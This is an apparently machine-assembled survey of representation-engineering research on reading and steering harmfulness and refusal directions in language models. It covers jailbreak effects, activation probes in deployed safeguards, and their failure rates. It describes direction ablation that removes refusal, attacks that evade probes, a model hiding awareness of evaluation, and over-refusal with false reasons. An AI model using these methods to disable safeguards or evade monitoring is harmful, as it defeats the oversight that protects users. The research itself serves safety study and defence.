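# Representation engineering for reading and controlling refusal and harmfulness in language models

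## What representation engineering is and where it came from

Representation engineering is a way of studying and changing a language model through the numbers it computes while it processes text. Researchers look for a pattern in those numbers that goes with a concept, such as honesty or harm, then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) introduced the name and applied the approach to about a dozen concepts, including the harmfulness of a user's request.

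A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of several dozen layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the activation. Each layer reads a running activation, called the residual stream, and adds its own contribution to it. Activations can contain information that does not appear in the model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated activations into English and found cases in which the activations of Anthropic's model Claude represented that it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention it.

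A list of 5,000 numbers is a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept. They score how strongly an activation expresses the concept by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. In two dimensions, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (2, 1) give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, while an activation of (−2, −1) scores −2.0. Steering means altering activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a direction to them.

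Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on special datasets. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists where this trained refusal tends to fail: on unsafe prompts unlike those in the training data, on prompts engineered to get past it, and over several turns of conversation. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model itself, that gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The output alone doesn't show whether a jailbroken model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway.

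### The 2023 paper and its claims

The paper had 21 authors from nine institutions. Andy Zou, the first author, and Dan Hendrycks, the last, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Zou was also at Carnegie Mellon University. Zou and colleagues made large claims for safety in an appendix on existential risk. They described their aim as reading and controlling an AI's "mind", and wrote that their work reduced the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. They also wrote that the work could backfire by leading developers and governments to worry less about deception and race harder to develop AI.

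They based the claim on being able to influence whether a model lies. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, their strongest method raised the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-13B from 35.9% to 54.0%. But the vectors came from contrasting a model told to be truthful with the same model told to be untruthful, and repeating a misconception is very different from concealing a plan. The experiments did not include a deceptively aligned model, so they support a claim only about everyday falsehoods.

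### Linear Artificial Tomography

The paper's reading method, Linear Artificial Tomography, borrows its name from medical scanning and has three steps.

The experimenter fills a task template with stimuli, which are short texts that differ in the concept being studied. For truthfulness, the template presents a question and an answer, asks the model to consider how truthful the answer is, and breaks off at the words "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The template is meant to make the model compute something about truthfulness at that point, so the model doesn't need to finish the sentence. When Zou and colleagues used the stimuli without the template, accuracy fell sharply. For behaviours such as lying, the experimenter runs the same text twice, once with a prompt that calls for the behaviour and once with a prompt that calls for its opposite.

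The next step is to choose the tokens at which to record the activation. The default for a concept is the last token of the template, where the model is about to predict the answer, and the default for a behaviour is every token of the response. This choice can affect accuracy considerably. In one test, the user's message included a random opinion about how happy a scenario was. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the accuracy of readings from the template's last token from 79.2% to 67.8%, while the accuracy of readings from the token "happiness" in the template fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%.

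The third step turns the recordings into a direction. The experimenter sorts the stimuli into pairs, typically 5 to 128 of them, and takes the difference within each pair. Writing H(s) for the activation on stimulus s, and aᵢ and bᵢ for the two members of pair i:

dᵢ = normalise(H(aᵢ) − H(bᵢ))

The subtraction cancels much of what the two texts share. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the differences dᵢ vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector v. The score of a new text x is the dot product H(x) · v.

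Principal component analysis suits unlabelled pairs because it ignores sign. If nobody knows which member of each pair is more truthful, some differences point towards truth and others away from it. Averaging the differences would cancel them out, but their spread along the axis remains. When the experimenter knows the order, the recipe flips the sign of every second difference, because standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. Without the flips, that step would remove much of the concept.

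The first principal component gives a line but doesn't indicate which end means "more" of the concept. A few labelled examples are needed to settle that, and often to choose which layer to read, so Zou and colleagues' description of the method as unsupervised needs qualifying. The component follows the widest spread in the data, which may not correspond to the intended concept. With only a handful of examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, some runs did much worse than average, which Zou and colleagues attributed to the first component picking up superficial features of the sample.

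Difference in means is simpler and uses labels from the start. The experimenter averages the activations on one set of prompts A, averages those on a contrasting set B, and subtracts:

r = mean of H(x) over A − mean of H(x) over B

The resulting vector, r, points from the centre of one set of activations to the centre of the other. The examples don't need to be paired, and the labels determine the vector's sign. However, r also captures any other systematic difference between the two sets, such as length or tone. The method is still in common use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), for example, computes its directions this way from prompts that have a chosen answer and prompts that do not.

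### Four kinds of evidence

A direction that predicts a label may play no part in what the model does. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguished four kinds of experiment.

| Kind | What the experimenter does | What a positive result supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | Scores new examples along the direction, including unfamiliar types | The activations carry information about the concept |
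| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the direction and compares with a baseline | The direction has a causal effect |
| Termination | Removes the direction, as in a lesion study, and measures the damage | The model needs it (necessity) |
| Recovery | Removes the concept entirely, then restores only the direction | The direction is enough (sufficiency) |

They ran the first three experiments on utility, roughly how pleasant a described situation is, and compared five ways of finding a direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression, a standard trained classifier, separated pleasant from unpleasant scenarios best, but steering with its direction changed the model's output little or not at all. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that predicted and steered well, but removing that direction caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. Principal component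 analysis worked in all three experiments, and difference in means did best overall.

The manipulation test was loose. The researchers cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then compared the two continuations, so a direction for cheerful wording would have passed as easily as one for utility. The researchers ran no recovery experiment on utility, and elsewhere in the paper they relied mainly on correlation and manipulation.

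All five constructions assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) treat the whole field as dependent on this hypothesis, and find much stronger support for the weak version (some concepts are linear) than for the strong one (all are). Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third. Because Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, they show that directions can behave this way, but not that a typical difference in means does. They are still a good reason to test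 a direction at its intended strength and together with any other directions it will be combined with.

### Earlier work

Most of the ingredients existed before October 2023. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, contributed the idea of finding a truth direction from contrasting pairs without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question both "Yes" and "No" and trains a small classifier on the activations of the two statements. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities it assigns to the two being true, training minimises

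(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term rewards probabilities for a statement and its negation that add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of assigning one half to everything. Properties other than truth may also satisfy these constraints. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most obvious difference within each pair, the "Yes" or "No" wording, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Linear Artificial Tomography relies on much the same assumption, though it did better in the 2023 comparison, averaging 82% against 69% on six language tasks.

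In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) moved from reading a model's activations to controlling its output. They used labelled answers to find directions associated with truthful statements at selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), then shifted activations along those directions as the model wrote. Alexander Turner and colleagues needed far less data. Their method, activation addition (also 2023), takes the difference between a model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts and adds it to the model's activations without changing its weights.

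The reading vector was only a modest advance over activation addition. On TruthfulQA with the 13-billion-parameter model, a variant of activation addition scored 38.8% and the reading vector scored 42.4%. The 54.0% score came from computing a fresh contrast for every input, which took more than three times as much computation to run. Zou and colleagues added breadth, the four-part standard of evidence, methods that train the change into the model, and an argument about what researchers should study.

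### Representations or neurons

Zou and colleagues begin their argument with two views of cognition from neuroscience. The view named after Charles Sherrington attributes cognition to connections between individual neurons, which researchers study by tracing circuits. The view named after John Hopfield attributes it to patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, and explaining it means studying the space those patterns form. Zou and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks from neurons and circuits upwards, on Sherrington's side and call it bottom-up. Their own approach is top-down and uses representations as the unit of analysis.

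"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" gives several reasons for studying representations rather than circuits. Complex systems have properties that their parts lack, so psychologists don't work from neurotransmitters, or programmers from assembly code, even where that would be possible in principle. Finding circuits also takes a great deal of manual work. Finally, some networks keep functioning after researchers delete whole layers, which the paper considers incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because it shows that networks have redundancy, and a redundant part can still have a job that researchers can describe. The paper does not call for an end to bottom-up work, and proposes building "staircases" between the levels.

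By 2025, criticism of interpretability had grown harsher. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, called its returns "roughly nonexistent" and doubted that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp. Their most recent example was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Google DeepMind had just deprioritized sparse autoencoders after they performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, likewise found that simple baselines outperformed them at steering.

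Later work on harmful requests shows that "roughly nonexistent" was too strong. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When the user stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the drop to harm-detecting features that, together with refusal features, drew the model's attention away from the right option. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. They described these findings as preliminary. Anthropic's interpretability team has nonetheless since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a shift from fully decomposing networks to nearer-term safety work and to studying models at several levels of abstraction.

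The premise that neurons are the wrong unit has held up less well. A neuron here is a single unit inside a layer that outputs one number. Many bottom-up researchers had also given up on neurons, because the same neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, and had replaced them with features learned by sparse autoencoders. Several groups reexamined neurons in 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic examples of neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Many learned features also turn out to be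 neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), 83.4% of the neuron-like features in a sparse autoencoder reappeared after retraining from a different random start, compared with 1.2% of the other features.

The most direct test came from Anthropic's fellows programme in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used no labelled examples to pick neurons in open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), relying instead on what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. These neurons were mostly better at spotting harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers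 trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

So a single neuron can work well for controlling behaviour, and the general argument against using single neurons no longer holds. The argument for using populations of neurons still has some support, since trained classifiers usually detect harm better, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The two approaches are also more alike in practice than the neuroscience makes them sound. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires, and that vector is a direction. The neuron's direction is already in the model's weights, whereas Linear Artificial Tomography has to compute one from contrasting texts.

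## Reading harmfulness, and telling it apart from refusal

Zou and colleagues used a reading vector to investigate why jailbroken models comply. They worked with Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chatbot, and took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The vector they computed from pairs of harmful and benign instructions classified held-out instructions as harmful or benign with over 90% accuracy.

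The researchers then applied two jailbreaks, one written by hand and one produced by an automated search. In a related test on 250 harmful requests, Vicuna refused 99% of them without a jailbreak, 65% with the handwritten one and 16% with the automated one. The accuracy of the reading vector stayed above 90% under both. Zou and colleagues concluded that something other than mistaking the requests for harmless ones must explain why the model complied. Their argument has three steps:

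1. The reading vector tracks whether the model registers a request as harmful.
2. The reading survives the jailbreak.
3. The model therefore complies even though it registers the harm.

### Whether the vector tracks harm

AdvBench consists of short commands, while ShareGPT contains whatever people typed into a chatbot, so the two sets differ in vocabulary, format and length as well as in harm. A vector that picked up only vocabulary could do well on held-out examples from the same two sources. It could also still classify a request as harmful after a jailbreak that leaves the wording of the request in place.

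In 2026, Maruyama and Pace showed how serious this problem can be in a study of 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. At each checkpoint they computed difference-in-means directions for seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violation, using up to 1,000 harmful prompts per category and as many harmless prompts from another dataset. They scored each direction by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores were near the maximum even close to initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. This is probably because certain words are common in one dataset and rare in the other, and even a random network gives different words different activations.

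The researchers then removed these cues. When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, early scores in some categories fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, though violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. On a dataset that replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its sentence structure, the untrained model scored near chance and improved over training. Early scores were high again when the harmless half of that dataset was rephrased, so sentence structure was also a cue.

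After chat training, scores were high even on the reworded prompts, so finished models seem to represent something closer to harm itself. Steering results also suggest this, since directions from the chat-trained checkpoints strongly increased refusal in the final model, while those from the earliest checkpoints mostly made its output incoherent. The comparison is slightly biased against the early directions, because training reorganises the activation space and a direction from an early checkpoint may mean nothing in the final model. Still, a model with no concept of harm could easily have matched Vicuna's 90%.

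### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A vector that captures more than vocabulary may still not represent harm. A well-trained chatbot refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a direction computed from such requests could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

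They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes later because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused.

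| Model's mistake | At the last instruction token | At the last prompt token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers a harmful request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Refuses a harmless request | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last prompt token. The difference in means at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. Other researchers had found a refusal direction at the last prompt token in 2024. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions is only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

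Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusal rates alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task to separate the two effects. They followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model should therefore answer with an agreeable word if it judges the request harmful, and with a word that sounds like a refusal if it judges the request harmless.

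The model answers "No" when asked about a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". The model answers "Certainly" when asked about a request to make a bomb. Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this answer to "No".

The model's answer of "Certainly" about the cake is the most informative result, because a direction that merely triggered refusal would not push the model towards an agreeable answer. The harmfulness direction must therefore do something else. Zhao and colleagues also concluded that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but the task is weaker evidence for this. For the cake, "No" is both the correct answer and the word that a push towards refusal would produce. For the bomb, the refusal direction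 did change the answer, presumably by favouring negative words. In the discussion of their forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they agreed that the refusal direction may produce refusal words rather than a decision to decline. They expected mixed results if the model could answer in its own words.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Maruyama and Pace likewise found that the directions for their seven categories never merged into one, with privacy the furthest from the rest. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average across categories, and may detect some kinds of harm poorly.

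Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness reading into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's separate model for detecting unsafe text. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two detectors' accuracies were closer across all the jailbreaks tested. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal, so the detector could help a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers. It offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights, because they can run the model without it.

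*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes another detector, which combines the activations of harm-related neurons from several layers. It substantially outperformed open-source guard models and had 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

### What jailbreaks change

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for only some of them. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B, using successful jailbreaks from three families. One family lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, as Zou and colleagues' account predicts. Another lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active. The third lowered both, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones. Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

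The family that left refusal active doesn't fit the paper's summary, which describes successful attacks as suppressing the refusal direction. In those cases the model complied despite a visible refusal signal, so a high reading on that direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. The results also depend on the layer. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in late layers, and the three families separated clearly at layer 27.

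Chua and colleagues then averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response and computed new directions for harmful and refusing text. For two of the families, including the one whose prompts had scored low on harmfulness, both signals returned strongly once the model began to write. For the family that had lowered both signals, they returned more weakly. By then the model had usually committed to answering. Chua and colleagues took this as a reason to train models to connect the two signals.

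A harm signal during the response may partly reflect the subject or vocabulary of the text the model has just written, rather than recognition of harm. This is because the response-side direction comes from comparing harmful answers with answers to unrelated harmless prompts. The signal is still useful for monitoring, because a detector that reads the response can catch requests that looked harmless at first.

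*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found another pattern of activations that often persisted even when a jailbreak suppressed the final refusal signal. The pattern comes before that signal and was found in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), the broadest survey of jailbreaks, gives less support to the idea that models fully represent the harm in a jailbroken prompt. It covers 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful prompts and seven models. ChatGPT rewrote each harmful prompt into a harmless one that kept most of its words and structure, a much tighter control than pairing AdvBench with ShareGPT. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction.

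The fall was largest in Vicuna-13B, the same kind of model in which Zou and colleagues found the reading stable. The two results are compatible because classification accuracy depends on whether harmful requests score above harmless ones, and a harmful request's score can drop a long way and still be higher. Zou and colleagues showed that the signal remained readable, but not that it was still strong enough to trigger a refusal.

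However, the size of the drop didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked. The two types that lowered the reading most were not the most successful, and one type that worked on about 96% of requests to a Qwen model lowered it relatively little.

An intervention by Ball and colleagues helps show how much the fall matters. For each jailbreak type, they computed the average shift it caused in the activations, then subtracted that shift while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. In Vicuna-13B, this cut the success rate from 100% to an average of 2.3%. When they removed the harmfulness component from the shift before subtracting it, 48% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector of equal size. So in Vicuna, much of what the jailbreaks had in common was a move away from harmfulness. But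 the harmfulness component didn't account for the whole effect even in Vicuna, and in MPT-7B, removing it made almost no difference (4.5% against 6.6%).

Zou and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for some jailbreaks. Other jailbreaks weaken the harm signal, and the model may then comply partly because it represents the request as less harmful.

### Probes in deployed safeguards

A company that wants to block dangerous requests needs a detector that works on real traffic, whether the direction it uses represents harm or something closely correlated with it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published work in January 2026 on probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes require little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

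Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token. Writing h for the activations from all layers joined into one long vector, the probe computes

z = w · h + b

where w is a learned direction and b is a constant. During training, the researchers average z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm, and convert the average into a probability of harm.

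Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a great deal.

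An earlier version of the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the system. At the threshold used, it refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. It almost matched a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned as a classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different errors, so combining them worked better than either alone.

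In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% that the research paper gives for its own version of the older design.

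Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to attack the system over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. These attacks are better evidence than the stored exchanges because the testers could adapt to the defence. But they tested the probe and classifier together, so the result doesn't establish Anthropic's claim that internal representations are "much harder to manipulate" than outputs. Ball and colleagues had shown that ordinary prompts can shift harmfulness readings considerably.

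Google DeepMind's results show more clearly where simple probes fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier. When setting the probes' thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

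| Error | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags an ordinary short request | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Misses a short attack | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses an attack in a very long input | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
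| Misses an attack using a known jailbreak | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Misses an attack that an AI has disguised | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole input, so a short harmful request barely changes the score when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score. It also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so it isn't limited to reading a single direction. This probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language model used as a classifier. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

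These figures are for the study's probes. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the paper does not give separate error rates for those. Kramár and colleagues also state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

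## Strengthening and removing refusal by changing activations

Vicuna-13B often complied with jailbroken requests that its activations still marked as harmful. Zou and colleagues therefore tried to restore refusal by strengthening the harmfulness signal while the model ran. They compared two ways of changing an activation R with a harmfulness vector v. The linear operator adds the vector to every activation:

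R′ = R + v

The piece-wise operator adds the vector if the activation's score, R · v, is positive and subtracts it if the score is negative:

R′ = R + sign(R · v) v

In both cases, researchers can multiply v by a number that sets the strength of the change. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the two operators have these effects on the scores of a harmful and a harmless request:

| Activation | Score before | After the linear operator | After the piece-wise operator |
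| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request, (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless request, (−1, −0.5) | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The linear operator makes every request look more harmful, so it risks making the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). The piece-wise operator pushes harmful and harmless requests further apart. But if a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score below zero, this operator makes the request look even more harmless. It also works only if zero is a sensible dividing line between harmful and harmless activations.

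Zou and colleagues tested both operators on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful:

| Vicuna-13B's response | No steering | Linear | Piece-wise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses harmful requests, no jailbreak | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Refuses harmful requests, handwritten jailbreak | 65% | 78% | 84% |
| Refuses harmful requests, automated jailbreak | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Answers harmless requests, no jailbreak | 94% | 86% | 88% |

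Steering restored most of the refusals that the automated jailbreak had removed, but it also made the model refuse about one more of every 16 harmless requests. The piece-wise operator's advantage on harmless requests was two percentage points, or about five requests out of 250, though the paper presents it as clearly better at avoiding over-refusal. The operator's advantage was clearest under the handwritten jailbreak. Both jailbreaks were fixed strings that worked on many models, so the test doesn't show how well steering would work against an attack designed for the steered model.

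Steering can also weaken refusal by accident. Zou and colleagues computed vectors for six emotions in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B from more than 1,200 short scenarios written by GPT-4. Without steering, the model complied with none of the harmful instructions in their test set. Adding the sadness vector left compliance at 0%, while adding the happiness vector raised it to 100%. They compared this to how people in a good mood tend to agree to requests. A simpler explanation is that refusals usually begin with an apology, and steering towards cheerful wording makes an apology less likely. A developer who steers a chatbot to sound happier needs to check that it still refuses harmful requests.

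### Comparing answers instead of requests

A vector computed from harmful and harmless requests may capture both their topics and how the model responds. In 2023, Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which keeps the request the same and varies only the answer. In experiments on Llama 2, they applied it to refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), among other behaviours.

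Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, set out the method. The experimenter writes questions that each have two possible answers, labelled A and B. For refusal, one answer declines a request and the other complies. For sycophancy, one answer agrees with the user's stated opinion and the other doesn't. The model processes each question twice, once followed by each letter, and the experimenter records the activation at the letter. Writing x for a question, y₊ for the answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ for the other, the steering vector is

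v = mean of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

The experimenter randomises which letter goes with the behaviour, because otherwise v would partly represent "A" or "B". Adding λv to the model's activations strengthens the behaviour if λ is positive and weakens it if λ is negative.

In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with a variant of the method that compares about 3,900 safe prompts with as many unsafe ones. They tested it on 2,000 harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and 210 harmless requests in a similar style. Steering raised refusal of the harmful requests from 45.1% to 68.6%, while a written instruction to behave responsibly raised it only to 49.9%. Refusal of the harmless requests rose from 5.2% to 7.1%, or about four more requests.

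Steering worked best when the harmful intent was explicit. It tended to fail on technical requests that could have an innocent purpose, such as questions about chemical mixtures. Some of the most dangerous requests are of this kind, so steering may protect less than the average improvement suggests.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the best-known case that refusal has a simple internal structure. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed the differences between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then selected one difference vector that affected refusal but changed other behaviour little.

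Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction largely ended refusal of harmful requests. Others have since used this finding to make modified versions of open-weight models that rarely refuse.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The models mostly stopped refusing when it was removed, which supports necessity. But a behaviour can have several necessary parts, so this result doesn't show that refusal depends on only one direction.

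Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the direction to intact chatbots is enough to trigger refusal. This is weaker evidence of sufficiency than the recovery experiment that Zou and colleagues had proposed would provide, because every other part of the refusal mechanism could still contribute.

Gemma gave a false reason for refusing the yoga request, which suggests that the vector represented harmfulness to some extent as well as refusal. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a difference in means can capture either concept, depending on which token's activations are used.

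### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many directions can control refusal. Instead of averaging activations, they used optimisation to search for vectors that cause refusal when added and suppress it when removed, with a penalty for changing the model's other answers. They then searched for whole regions of such vectors, which they called concept cones. A cone contains every combination

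λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because the second vector includes a negative amount of b₂ and would partly work against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

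Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, a second direction at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing, although each additional one had a weaker effect. Suppressing several together had a larger effect than suppressing one, which suggests that they act on partly separate mechanisms.

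Whether models ordinarily use all these directions is less clear, since optimisation can find vectors that have an effect when added but rarely occur in normal text. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by showing that changing the prompt alone could suppress one of the independent directions. They also acknowledged optimising every direction towards the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

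Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for different refusal directions by computing difference-in-means vectors for 11 categories of reasons to refuse in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities or treated the model as a human. The cosine similarity between two of the vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The vectors for safety categories were generally more similar to one another than to the rest.

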